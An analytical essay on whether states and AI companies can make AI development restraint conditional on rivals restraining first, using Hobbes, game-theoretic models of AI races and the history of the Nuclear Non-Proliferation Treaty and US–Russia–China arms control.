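# Can AI restraint be made conditional on others restraining first?

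## What it means to make AI restraint conditional

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, called for slower AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him, according to NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*. President Donald Trump replied that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". Amodei also wanted to keep advanced chips from China, and the state-run newspaper Global Times dismissed his essay as a "Cold War playbook", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026).

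Capability restraint means deliberately not developing an AI capability one could otherwise build, or developing it more slowly. A state or company makes its restraint conditional when it ties what it will do to what others do. Restraint can also be unconditional. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, describes one developer that drops out of the race because it refuses to be the one that destroys humanity, even if someone else is going to do it anyway, and another that uses its lead over rivals to do safety work. Either can act alone, but developers that stay in the race still pose the danger, and a lead gives time for safety work only until rivals catch up. Most proposals therefore involve several parties, and most are conditional.

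### Two senses of "reasonable"

A party that refuses to stop until its rival stops may be arguing from prudence that holding back first would leave it exposed. Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'* reports that Trump argued this way in a CBS interview in November 2026. He said he did not "mind guardrails" but opposed any rules that would put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China.

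The party may instead be arguing that it is unfair for others to ask for restraint they will not practice themselves. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, quoted in the Los Angeles Times, said that Beijing sees the United States asking for cooperation on safety while restricting China's access to the most advanced computing power, and wonders what that cooperation would consist of. The Chinese experts interviewed in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) went further, saying that the Americans who want to slow down and those who refuse to stop share the aim of containing China.

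The two claims call for different evidence. Judging the first requires knowing how fast the rival would gain, how soon anyone would notice, and whether the party that stopped could recover. Judging the second requires knowing what each side has already given up and what each would give up now. A party can be right about one claim and wrong about the other. A leader (the party ahead) whose margin is a few weeks has good reason to fear stopping first, but the follower can still fairly object to a demand that it stop while the leader carries on. Having both sides take the same step doesn't settle the matter either, because if both stop today, the leader keeps its lead. The follower may then think that a fair bargain has to compensate it for staying behind or let it catch up, which is what the leader feared.

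Thomas Hobbes put both senses into a single rule. In the chapter of *Leviathan* (1651) called *Of the First and Second Natural Laws, and of Contracts*, he imagines people with no government, each with a right to do anything that seems to serve survival. For fairness, Hobbes argues that reason requires each of them to be willing to lay down that right "when others are so too", and to be content with as much liberty against others as they would allow others against themselves. For prudence, he argues that if the others will not lay down their right, a person who did so alone would only "expose himself to prey", which nobody has a duty to do. But his first law requires everyone to seek peace as far as there is hope of getting it, so a party that may refuse to go first still has to find out whether the others are willing.

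### Who goes first

The leader can stop first, the follower can stop first, or they can stop together. A leader that stops first risks losing its lead, and a follower that stops first risks being left behind for good, because the leader can carry on. The general problem, as Hobbes puts it, is that "he that performeth first, has no assurance the other will perform after." He thinks words are too weak to hold back ambition, avarice and anger unless people also fear some power that can punish them. Without such a power, he argues, any reasonable suspicion voids an agreement that neither side has yet carried out.

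A common power removes the problem. Hobbes says that under a government the fear of being cheated is no longer reasonable, so whichever party is due to act first must act. Companies in one country are in a very different position from the United States and China, because their government can hold them all to the same rule, while the two countries have no government above them. Carlsmith is comparatively hopeful about restraint among companies in one country.

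Hobbes also thinks that the excuse disappears once the other side has delivered. A prisoner of war whose captor spares his life and trusts him to send the ransom must send it, even though he promised out of fear. By the same reasoning, a state that stopped first would put its rival under a real obligation, but Hobbes thinks words alone bind people weakly, so it would be rash to count on the rival honoring it. And although he excuses the weak from performing first without assurance, he doesn't excuse them from keeping a poor bargain. A weak prince who accepts a bad peace from a stronger one has to keep it, unless some new and just cause of fear arises.

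Stopping together spares either party from stopping first, but it removes less of the risk than it seems to. Handing over a prisoner happens once, while not building something goes on for as long as the agreement lasts, and either side could start again on any day. The parties have therefore replaced the single risk of stopping first with a long series of smaller risks. How much each of those matters depends on verification, the means by which one party checks that another is keeping a limit.

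### Four forms of condition

How a party words its condition also matters a great deal. A precondition is a demand that the other side restrain itself first. A party gives up nothing by making this demand, and the other side bears all the risk of going first. If both sides set this precondition, neither will ever restrain itself, even if both would be glad to.

A pledge that binds only once enough others have signed avoids this deadlock. Each party can sign early without danger because the pledge binds no one until the agreed number is reached, and then binds all signatories at once. Most campaigners for a pause in AI development want something like this, judging by the statements collected in Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*. The activist group PauseAI asks for a treaty that China must also sign. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of a halt, wants enough major powers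 to express willingness so that no country puts itself at a disadvantage by agreeing. David Krueger, a speaker at the protests, proposes that company leaders agree to a conditional pause first, followed by the United States and China, and then the rest of the world.

The statements appear in a satirical dialogue in which one speaker keeps proposing a mutual pause and the other keeps mistaking it for a unilateral one. Because the dialogue is invented, it isn't evidence of how common the mistake is. But the mistake is easy to make, because anyone who wants a mutual pause has to start by asking a particular government, usually their own, to propose it, and a listener can mistake this for asking that government to pause first.

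Reciprocal restraint is a continuing arrangement in which each party holds back only while the other does. The threat to resume sustains it, but that threat deters little if the injured side would learn of a breach too late to respond. Under an exit clause, a party instead restrains itself now and names the events that would release it. Hobbes offers a useful test for these clauses. An agreement can be voided only by something that arose after the parties made it, some new fact or sign that the other does not mean to perform, because a fear that did not stop a party from promising cannot excuse it from keeping the promise. A state that signs knowing its rival could cheat may therefore leave when it sees signs of cheating, but not merely because cheating is possible, since an exit clause that allowed this would not bind anyone.

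A single treaty could combine several of these devices by coming into force once enough states have signed and letting each of them leave if another breaks it.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Whether "I will if you will" is believable depends on what each side would want to do after the other had stopped. Game theory has two standard models of this choice. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone, so each does best by cooperating if the other cooperates and by defecting if the other defects. A promise to stop once the rival has stopped is suspect in a prisoner's dilemma, because the side that made it would then do better by breaking it, whereas in a stag hunt keeping the promise would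 be in that side's own interest.

Carlsmith doubts the common assumption that a race to build dangerous AI is a prisoner's dilemma. In his example, two countries could each build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. If you alone build it, there is a 50% chance of human extinction and a 50% chance of a world order on your terms. If your rival builds it first, the risk of extinction is 60%, and the survivors live under your rival's order. If neither of you rushes, the risk falls to 10%, and the resulting order is somewhere between the other two in value. There is a strong case for rushing if your rival is going to rush, but if your rival waits, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, and winning may well not be worth that.

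Carlsmith puts no values on the outcomes, so the arithmetic from here on is added to his example. Suppose extinction is worth 0 to you and your own order is worth 1. Rushing alone is then worth 0.5. Waiting while the rival waits is worth 0.9 times the value of the shared outcome, so it beats rushing only if the shared outcome is worth more than 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. Carlsmith gives no figure for the case where both rush, so suppose each has an even chance of finishing first. The table shows your expected value when the rival's order is worth 0.2 to you and when it is worth 0. In both cases, the value of the shared outcome is halfway between the value of the rival's order and 1.

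| What happens | Rival's order worth 0.2, shared outcome 0.6 | Rival's order worth 0, shared outcome 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| You rush, rival waits | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both rush | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| You wait, rival rushes | 0.08 | 0 |

The middle column is a stag hunt and the right-hand column is a prisoner's dilemma. They differ only in how much a government dislikes living under its rival. If it values the shared outcome halfway between its own order and the rival's, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma when the rival's order is worth less than one ninth of its own. On these numbers, a government faces a prisoner's dilemma only if it thinks the rival's victory is nearly as bad as extinction, and some people do talk that way. The result also assumes that a joint slowdown leaves only a 10% risk, which is generous. If the remaining risk were 30%, the game would be a stag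 hunt only if the shared outcome were worth more than 0.71, and the rival's order more than 0.43.

The odds of disaster matter as much as the values. Carlsmith draws on Grace (2022) for his game theory. *Let's think about slowing down AI* begins with a simple arms race in which building weapons uses up one unit and whoever has more weapons takes ten units from the other side. Building is always the better move. Grace then adds a chance that any building at all destroys everything both sides have. At 50%, a side that builds alone loses one unit on average, while nobody loses anything if both abstain. If the other side builds, a side loses six units on average by building too and ten by abstaining, so the best move is to do whatever the other side does. Working through her payoffs at other odds shows that building is always best when the chance of destruction is below 45% and never best when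 it is above 90%. Grace says the parameters are made up, so these percentages shouldn't be read as thresholds for real governments. But the example still shows that two governments with the same weapons and ambitions can be in different games because they hold different beliefs about the risk. A party that expects near-certain death from building gains nothing by building, whatever its rival does, so it has no reason to make its restraint conditional.

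In a stag hunt, each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do, and talk can change that expectation. In the middle column, waiting is the better bet only if you are more than 84% sure that the rival will wait too. A government that was 90% sure would wait, but it would race if its confidence fell to 80%, even if neither side's weapons or wishes had changed. This is why Carlsmith warns that an attitude of "obviously our opponents will defect, so obviously we will too" can bring about the defection it predicts. Such talk would do no harm in a prisoner's dilemma, where both sides would race anyway. Trump's remark to CBS that "If we don't have it, China's going to have it" is therefore harmless realism if the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, but it makes the worse outcome more likely if they are in a stag hunt. Talk can also make restraint more likely, and the country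 in the lead need not be the one to start it. Grace points out that if fear of China were all that kept the United States from slowing down, China would be very well placed to propose that both do.

Carlsmith, crediting the writer Holden Karnofsky, points out that neither game describes a party that does not believe in the danger. If such a party puts the risk of extinction at zero in the example above, racing against a racing rival is worth 0.6 to it, the same as a joint slowdown. It would therefore gain nothing from an agreement, even one that everybody keeps, and would be worse off under one if it expects to win the race. Better inspections would not persuade it to join, because they reduce the fear of being cheated but don't give it a reason to want the agreement.

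It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a party would restrain itself if others did. In September Trump called the idea of AI taking over "a hoax", as Financial Express reported. In November he was open to guardrails, and later that month, at a summit in Shenzhen, he said that AI had "some bad elements" needing careful management and that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026). A leader might say all of this whether or not he would stop if he were sure China would too, and only an offer from China to meet that condition would show which.

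## The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: the weaker states forgo first

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970, is the largest case of followers restraining themselves first. Almost every government without nuclear weapons has promised never to acquire them and lets inspectors check. The five governments that already had them (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) promised only to negotiate about giving theirs up.

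*Just and Unjust Proliferation* (Bass, 2020) recounts that in 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. The treaty is only part of the reason, but it is hard to call the arrangement a failure. It does seem unfair, and many of the states that first agreed to forgo nuclear weapons say the nuclear-armed states never kept their side of the bargain.

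### What each side promised

Articles I and II divide the parties into two classes. The nuclear-weapon states may not give nuclear weapons to anyone or help others build them, and all other parties agree not to make or receive them. Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a device before 1 January 1967, so no state that tested later can qualify. India, which first tested in 1974, could join the treaty only by giving up its weapons.

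Article III makes the weaker states' promise verifiable. It requires states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, meaning inspections and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), on all their peaceful nuclear activities. The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), required talks on a safeguards agreement to begin within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force and the agreement to take effect within eighteen months of the start of talks. The nuclear-weapon states have no such duty, but they voluntarily accept some inspections at a tiny fraction of their facilities.

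In return, the weaker states get two things. Article IV recognizes an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear technology and promises cooperation in using it. (Article V also promised them the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which turned out to be worthless.) Article VI obliges every party to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament. Disarmament has no deadline, since "at an early date" applies only to the arms race, and no agency monitors it. A state could in principle negotiate forever without breaking the letter of the article.

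Because Article VI binds all parties, the nuclear powers can also answer that others must first make disarmament safe. According to Tannenwald's *Justice and Fairness in the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2013), they argue that they cannot disarm until the world has dealt with states such as Iran and North Korea. Whether the stronger states keep their promise then depends on the weaker states' good behavior, and each state that has forgone nuclear weapons must wait for governments it doesn't control to act.

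Two other provisions protected the states that went first. The treaty took effect only after the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and forty other states had ratified it, so no state that signed early had to forgo nuclear weapons alone. Article X lets a party leave on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have endangered its supreme interests. This resembles Hobbes's rule that only a new fact can release a party from its promise, except that the departing state judges for itself whether the fact is serious enough. By Hobbes's standard, slow disarmament would be a poor reason to leave, since states could see in 1968 that Article VI set no deadline.

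### The promise from 1995 to 2026

The treaty originally gave the weaker states a second form of leverage. Article X called for a conference after 25 years, at which a majority would decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for a fixed period. A fixed extension would have let the weaker states ask later what the nuclear powers had done toward disarmament, but the 1995 conference extended the treaty indefinitely.

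In exchange for the extension, the weaker states received a statement of principles which, Tannenwald says, was the first to name the elimination of all nuclear weapons, and not just negotiation, as the treaty's goal. Egypt, Syria and other Arab states also held out for a resolution, aimed at Israel, calling on every state in the Middle East to join. Neither document set a penalty for failure. After 1995 the weaker states' restraint was permanent, while the stronger states' disarmament duty still had no deadline. The weaker states' only remaining threat was to leave the treaty, which would have hurt their own security.

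Three years later a group of governments including Brazil, Egypt, Ireland and South Africa formed the New Agenda Coalition. They complained that the nuclear powers would not commit clearly to eliminating their arsenals and seemed to regard the weapons as permanent. At the 2000 Review Conference the Coalition won much of the language it wanted. The conference agreed on thirteen practical steps, including an "unequivocal undertaking" by the nuclear powers to eliminate their arsenals, a ban on nuclear tests, and talks to end the production of material for bombs. At the 2005 conference the United States and other nuclear powers refused to acknowledge any obligation to pursue the steps, and Tannenwald calls that conference the low point of the process.

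In 2010 the parties agreed on a plan that included a conference by 2012 on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction. The conference did not take place on time, and Egypt's delegation walked out of a preparatory meeting in 2013. Its ambassador, Hisham Badr, said the region felt it had been "tricked into giving concessions for promises that never materialized."

The Review Conferences of 2015 and 2022 ended without agreement, and so did the next one, on 22 May 2026, as the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* records. By the last day, the draft no longer included a direct call for Washington and Moscow to negotiate a successor to New START, the treaty limiting their arsenals, which had expired in February. According to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026), it also no longer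 mentioned Iran's "non-compliance" or expressed concern about North Korea.

*Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (Lederer, 2026) reports that the conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not say who had blocked the text. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) blames references to Iran's nuclear program that the United States apparently insisted on keeping. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, describes this as the third deadlock in a row over a single regional issue. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the five nuclear powers' resistance to serious talks on disarmament. These explanations are compatible, since the quarrel over Iran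 can explain why no text passed and the five powers' resistance can explain why the text had so little in it.

Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime", according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*. That seems too strong for the treaty itself. The conference works by consensus among 191 parties, so one government can block any document, and the delegates who disagreed over this one kept affirming their support for the treaty. But the failure does show how little the weaker states can extract. In November, *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 Non-Proliferation* (Khotcholava, 2026) still found the parties divided over every part of the bargain: disarmament, nonproliferation and peaceful uses.

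### Is it fair for some to keep what others forgo?

France already had the bomb when it objected to the draft treaty in the 1960s. In a note quoted in Dombey's *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, a French embassy complained that the draft "sanctions the supremacy of some countries over the rest". India, which had never signed the treaty, made the fullest statement of that complaint thirty years later.

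India tested nuclear weapons on 11 and 13 May 1998. Singh (1998), an adviser to India's prime minister, defended the tests in *Against Nuclear Apartheid*. He argues that all nations' security interests are equal and legitimate. The nuclear powers' own conduct, he says, shows that they think deterrence works, and he asks "by what reasoning will it not work in India?" He argues that a state can safely do without nuclear weapons only if everybody disarms or somebody protects it, and that neither was true for India. China attacked India in 1962 and tested a bomb in 1964, and India's search for outside guarantees in the following years failed. He says that most other countries had a nuclear power or a nuclear ally behind them, and that only Africa and southern Asia were left out. In his view, the treaty's 1995 extension then made the five powers' arsenals legitimate forever. He concludes that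 India was entitled to arm until the world disarmed or gave it equal security.

The first two premises are hard to answer. The weak one is that a state without protection cannot safely abstain. On Singh's own map, Africa also lay outside every nuclear umbrella, yet African states abstained, and South Africa gave up weapons it had already built. Singh would reply that no nuclear-armed neighbor had recently invaded them. That is fair, but it rests his case on India's particular danger instead of equal rights, and his critics dispute that danger. An article in Himal, a South Asian magazine, argued that better relations with China and other neighbors had left India safer before the tests than it had been ten years earlier. Pakistan, which held its own tests on 28 and 30 May, could also make the same claim as Singh.

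The American political scientist Joseph Nye, who had run nonproliferation policy under President Jimmy Carter, defended the treaty in a 1985 article, "NPT: The Logic of Inequality". In the Taipei Times (2005), he writes that it would be best if nobody had invented the bomb, but that nobody can go back to a world without the knowledge of how to build it. He adds that states debating the matter in 1939 might have dropped the principle of "all or none" if they had known that Hitler's Germany would get a bomb. If all countries agreed to disarm now, he argues, some might cheat, and the successful cheats would probably be closed, authoritarian states.

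Nye's moral premises are that we should judge impartially and consider consequences. His factual premise is that each new nuclear state raises the risk of accidents, theft by terrorists and further proliferation by its neighbors, and that much of this risk falls on people who never agreed to bear it. Impartial countries could therefore accept a few states having the bomb if those states keep it for self-defense, take special care not to use it, use it to protect the independence of all states, and reduce their arsenals as political conditions permit. He thought in 2005 that the treaty came "close to reflecting such conditions", and concluded that other states may press a state that starts seeking the bomb to stop.

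This argument also constrains the nuclear powers. If one of them breaks the conditions, it loses the justification for its privilege, even if more nuclear states would still be dangerous. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to send the Soviet weapons on its soil back to Russia in exchange for security guarantees. Russia later invaded, which plainly broke the condition about protecting other states' independence. The nuclear powers also decide for themselves when political conditions permit cuts. Nye says that Article VI doesn't require prompt disarmament unless disarmament would enhance stability, so a government that always finds the moment unstable can keep its weapons and still claim to meet his standard.

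Tannenwald accepts that rules may treat states unequally if there is a principled basis for it. For this treaty, she says, the basis was a bargain under which the inequality would end. But she argues that the nuclear powers have not treated it as temporary. They modernize their arsenals, they reject proposals for a body to monitor disarmament, and Britain and France signed a fifty-year pact to cooperate on maintaining their stockpiles. Inspections and punishments fall almost entirely on states without nuclear weapons. She concludes that a treaty meant to transform the world has become a way to manage the existing order for the benefit of the strong, and that it will lose its legitimacy unless this changes. She allows that the inequality may last a long time, but thinks it must eventually end.

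Most states seem to reason much as Tannenwald does. PONARS Eurasia notes that governments sometimes accept formally different rules for different kinds of state as legitimate. But they want a reason for the difference other than which states got nuclear weapons first.

New Paradigms Forum's *Haves and Have-Nots* observes that some people respond to the treaty's discrimination by calling for abolition, and others by calling for more states to have nuclear weapons. Letting every state have the bomb would treat states equally, but it would be far more dangerous, including for people in countries that preferred to abstain. Fairness and safety together therefore favor cuts by the existing nuclear states. Bass reaches a similar position. He finds most arguments for acquiring nuclear weapons badly flawed, and thinks that much of the case against new arsenals also obliges the existing nuclear states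 to move toward disarmament.

### Does hypocrisy cancel the request?

A party has standing when it can fairly demand something of another party or blame it for refusing. A government that modernizes its own missiles while lecturing others on the uselessness of nuclear weapons has very little standing. Nye argues that nonproliferation isn't hypocritical if it rests on an impartial and realistic estimate of the risks. He is right in principle, but an impartial estimate must also cover the estimator's own arsenal. His estimate in *Nuclear Ethics Revisited* includes how often a region's governments fall, how many civil wars it has and how firmly civilians control the military. These tests are reasonable, but India could have claimed to pass several of them in 1998, and some of the recognized nuclear powers would have failed at least one at some point in their history.

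Even if the nuclear powers have no standing to ask a weaker state to forgo the bomb, that state still has its own reasons to forgo it. If it builds one merely to win an argument with hypocrites, its neighbor may still build one too, and the chance of an accident still goes up.

Countries without nuclear weapons can also ask Iran to abstain. South Africa dismantled its weapons, and Brazil and Ireland have none, so they can make the request without hypocrisy. They have the same interest in Iran's answer as the United States has. Nye's point that third parties may reject risks imposed on them fits these countries better than it fits the United States.

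Hypocrisy does affect the weaker state's reasons in one way, because what a government does with its own weapons is evidence of what they are worth. Mohamed ElBaradei, a former head of the IAEA quoted by Tannenwald, said that in today's world "if you have nuclear weapons, you are buying power". If the governments with the most experience of these weapons refuse to give them up, others may sensibly infer that they are useful. This is the best part of Singh's case, since it doesn't depend on resentment. But it only shows that the weapons are useful to states that already have large, protected arsenals. Nye argues that a state still building such an arsenal passes through a "valley of vulnerability", in which it is dangerous enough to provoke an attack but too weak to deter one.

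A broken promise is a stronger complaint than hypocrisy. But even if the weaker states agreed to forgo nuclear weapons in exchange for disarmament, one reason for them to keep abstaining is that they also get each other's abstention. Brazil, for example, gets Argentina's, and Argentina has kept its commitment. A state that left the treaty to punish Washington or Moscow would be breaking its word to more than 180 governments that had kept theirs. Refusing to make further concessions would be more proportionate, and many of the weaker states do refuse.

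### Do cuts by the strong make others abstain?

Scholars call this the linkage question. American supporters of arms control say that the nuclear powers' failure to disarm weakens everyone's commitment to the treaty. Conservative critics say that governments base their decisions about the bomb on security, and that India, Iran and North Korea would have wanted it whatever the United States did with its own arsenal. Tannenwald quotes one critic who called the unfairness complaint "a cynical rationalization", and answers that states with no interest in building a bomb make the same complaint.

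The simplest evidence favors the critics. Nye puts the world's warheads at about fifty thousand at their Cold War peak and about thirteen thousand in 2023, a fall of roughly three quarters. In the roughly four decades since he wrote *Nuclear Ethics*, the number of nuclear-armed states rose from eight to nine, as Pakistan and North Korea acquired weapons and South Africa gave its up. Large cuts did not stop the two new nuclear states. More states might have armed without the cuts, though, and two cases are too few to support a firm conclusion.

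Matthew Kroenig tested the idea statistically in the *Journal of Peace Research* in 2016. He compared the size of the American arsenal over time with other states' decisions to explore, pursue or acquire nuclear weapons, their sensitive nuclear help to others, and their votes on nonproliferation in the UN Security Council. He found no relationship with any of them, and argued that states make these decisions for security, economic and political reasons.

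The result counts against the claim that fewer American warheads will by themselves mean fewer nuclear states. It is weaker evidence about linkage in general. The size of the American arsenal has only one value each year for the whole world, so its effect is hard to separate from that of everything else that changed in the same years, such as the end of the Cold War. States also acquire nuclear weapons so rarely that a modest effect would be difficult to detect. And the number of warheads may be the wrong thing to measure. Tannenwald cites scholarship suggesting that other states care about signs that the nuclear powers don't mean to keep their weapons forever, such as ratifying the test ban or renouncing first use. A government could halve its stockpile but still signal that it means to keep the rest by ordering new missiles for the remaining warheads.

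Jeffrey Knopf, who reviewed the argument in a 2012 *International Security* article, thought that disarmament and nonproliferation are probably linked, but more weakly and less directly than advocates of disarmament suggest.

Much of the disagreement goes away if we separate two decisions that the cuts might influence. The critics have the better argument about whether a state builds a bomb, but Tannenwald has a stronger case about whether states that have already abstained will do more. In 2010 the nuclear powers could not persuade the nonaligned states to accept enhanced inspections. Brazil's delegate later told a preparatory meeting that the parties should "shun attempts to further increase the imbalance" between the two classes of state. These refusals explicitly cited fairness, but Tannenwald admits that security threats and economic interests may also have played a part, and a government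 that wants to avoid intrusive inspections has good reason to describe its reluctance as a matter of principle.

The Review Conferences are another rough test of whether restraint by the strong leads to agreement. The 2010 conference succeeded after President Barack Obama had pledged to seek a world without nuclear weapons and signed New START with Russia, which suggests that the success was linked to US restraint. But the 2015 and 2022 conferences failed while New START was still in force, and Tannenwald herself thinks the 2010 agreement would probably have been impossible without the deal on the Middle East. Restraint by the strong seems to make agreement easier, but not to be enough on its own.

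### Why most states accepted, and what AI offers instead

Most states gave up nuclear weapons because doing so served their own security. In the Taipei Times, Nye says the treaty rests primarily on self-interest and prudence. A government's greatest nuclear fear is usually a nearby rival, and if the rival also abstains, neither needs the bomb. Inspections give each reason to believe the other is abstaining. This works even if the United States keeps thousands of warheads, as long as they don't threaten either state. It worked badly for India, whose rival China was one of the five states the treaty recognizes as nuclear powers. Egypt has abstained even though its neighbor Israel is an undeclared nuclear power, but it has protested Israel's exemption for decades.

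AI has only a partial counterpart to this. Two middle powers could agree not to build dangerous systems, and each would gain from the other's restraint. China, the main follower in frontier AI, has no such partner, because the rival it fears most is the leader, the United States. If India or France held back, that would do little to offset China's loss from falling further behind.

Many states that did have a nuclear-armed enemy could rely on an alliance instead of building their own bomb. Nye counts American guarantees among the reasons the bomb didn't spread as widely as Kennedy had feared. In Nye's account, the guarantees are believable because American soldiers are present and would share the danger in an attack. The small garrison in West Berlin could never have defended the city, but it made American abandonment much less likely. The leader in AI could similarly offer its allies protection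 against AI-enabled attacks, and access to systems that they agreed not to build. It could hardly offer this to China. Even allies would find it less complete than a nuclear umbrella, because much of the value of advanced AI is economic, and they would still lack an AI industry of their own.

Compensation was the most troubled part of the nuclear bargain. The plants that enrich uranium for a reactor can also enrich it for a bomb, so suppliers have increasingly asked states to give up enrichment as well and buy fuel from abroad. The United Arab Emirates agreed. South Korea's leaders thought it unfair that Japan could enrich and they could not. The Hiroshima Report (2013) adds that developing countries have no seat in the "exporter clubs" that write the rules of trade. India never signed the treaty, but in 2008 the suppliers' group let it buy nuclear technology and keep its weapons, a better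 deal than some signatories got. Pakistan demanded the same exception, didn't get it, and blocked talks on ending the production of bomb material. A state deciding whether to go first could reasonably conclude that it would get better terms by holding out.

AI has a close counterpart to foreign reactor fuel. A company can let people in another country use its model over the internet while keeping the model itself, so they get the benefits without the means to build the next one. The follower would depend on a supplier that can cut it off, and South Korea and others disliked that same dependence for fuel. The United States currently offers China much less than Article IV does, since it restricts the chips China would need for both civilian and military AI, and Beijing has made the familiar charge of hypocrisy.

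Inspection is less effective for AI than for nuclear weapons. The IAEA looks for particular materials and a few kinds of facility that a weapons program needs. Large data centers are also hard to hide, but counting the chips in one doesn't show whether they are training a forbidden model or serving customers.

A follower also gives up more by stopping partway in AI than in nuclear weapons. Half a bomb program earns nothing and may invite an attack, so a state that abandons one early can lose little and may become safer. An AI company or country sells what it has built at every stage, and its next model is usually worth more than its last. It faces no unprofitable and dangerous middle stage that would discourage it from continuing, and a promise to stop means giving up income from the first day.

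An undated promise by the leader would also be riskier for an AI follower than for the states that abstained from nuclear weapons in 1970. Those states still face the same kind of weapon, in far smaller numbers than at its peak. If an AI follower stopped while the leader kept building and only promised to negotiate, it could face a much more capable rival within a few years, with less chance of catching up if the negotiations failed.

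## Nuclear arms reductions: the largest arsenals cut first

China shares the Article VI duty to negotiate on disarmament, but it has far fewer warheads than the United States or Russia. As the follower, it refuses to accept limits until those two leaders have cut much further.

In the white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (State Council Information Office, 2025), the Chinese government argues that countries with the largest arsenals have "special and primary responsibilities" for disarmament. It wants them to "continue to make drastic and substantive reductions" that are verifiable, irreversible and legally binding. All the nuclear-weapon states would join the negotiations "when conditions are ripe."

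China does not say how low the larger arsenals must go, though it has been more exact in the past. In 1982 it told a UN session on disarmament that it would join once the two superpowers had stopped testing, improving and making nuclear weapons and had cut their arsenals by half. Both have since cut by much more than half, although neither has stopped improving its weapons. In July 2020, as Lee reported in *Chinese Foreign Ministry*, China offered to join US–Russian talks if the United States cut its arsenal to the size of China's. The Arms Control Association, in *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity*, complains that Beijing has long used its formula to justify avoiding serious arms control. The lack of a stated number supports that complaint, because a party that never says what would satisfy it can keep refusing indefinitely.

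China is right about the size of the gap. In *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate that in January 2026 the United States had 3,700 usable warheads, Russia 4,400 and China 620. The United States and Russia each had nearly 1,800 of theirs on missiles or at bases with operational forces, while China had perhaps 34. The United States and Russia also each had more than a thousand retired warheads waiting to be dismantled.

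The United States replies that China's stockpile is growing. Secretary of State Marco Rubio, quoted in Kimball (2026), *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach*, said that real arms control is impossible without China because its stockpile is "vast and rapidly growing". "Vast" overstates the size of a stockpile one sixth as large as the American one, but it has grown by half in three years, based on an estimate of about 410 warheads in 2023 cited in The Straits Times' *Trump says nuclear arms limits with China, Russia will be very hard*. The article also cites a Pentagon projection of more than 1,000 by 2030. China added only about 20 warheads in 2025, on SIPRI's figures, and would have to add 75 to 95 a year to reach 1,000 by then. It could probably speed up, since Kristensen and Korda think it already has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either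 the United States or Russia. Even with 1,000 warheads, China would have only about a quarter as many as either country, according to Defence Industry Europe.

China also has a security reason to enlarge its arsenal. A small arsenal deters only if enough of it would survive a surprise attack, and the Carnegie Endowment (2019) found that Chinese experts widely doubted theirs would. American missile defenses might also stop some of the surviving missiles. These are fair reasons to refuse a low limit today, but they don't explain why China won't name a limit it would accept later.

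### After New START

New START was the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals. According to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms* (2026), it allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic (long-range) warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It also capped launchers and bombers, deployed or not, at 800, and let each side inspect the other's bases up to 18 times a year. It did not cover stored warheads or short-range weapons. The pandemic halted inspections in 2020, the war in Ukraine disrupted them further, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. When the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, the two largest arsenals had no caps for the first time in more than half a century (Isachenkov and Keaten, 2026).

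President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to New START's central limits while the two countries negotiated a replacement. Trump rejected the offer, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), and his administration called for a new era of arms control that would include China. China urged Washington to accept Putin's offer but would not join any talks itself. The day after the treaty expired, China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, said that China would not take part "at this stage" (Arms Control Association, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). In April, the Chinese arms control official Sun Xiaobo dismissed the American proposal as an attempt by "the country with the largest nuclear arsenal" to shift its responsibilities onto others (*Statement by Sun Xiaobo, Director-General of the Department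 of Arms Control*, 2026). By SIPRI's figures, however, Russia has the largest arsenal, and Sun praised Russia's proposal in the same speech.

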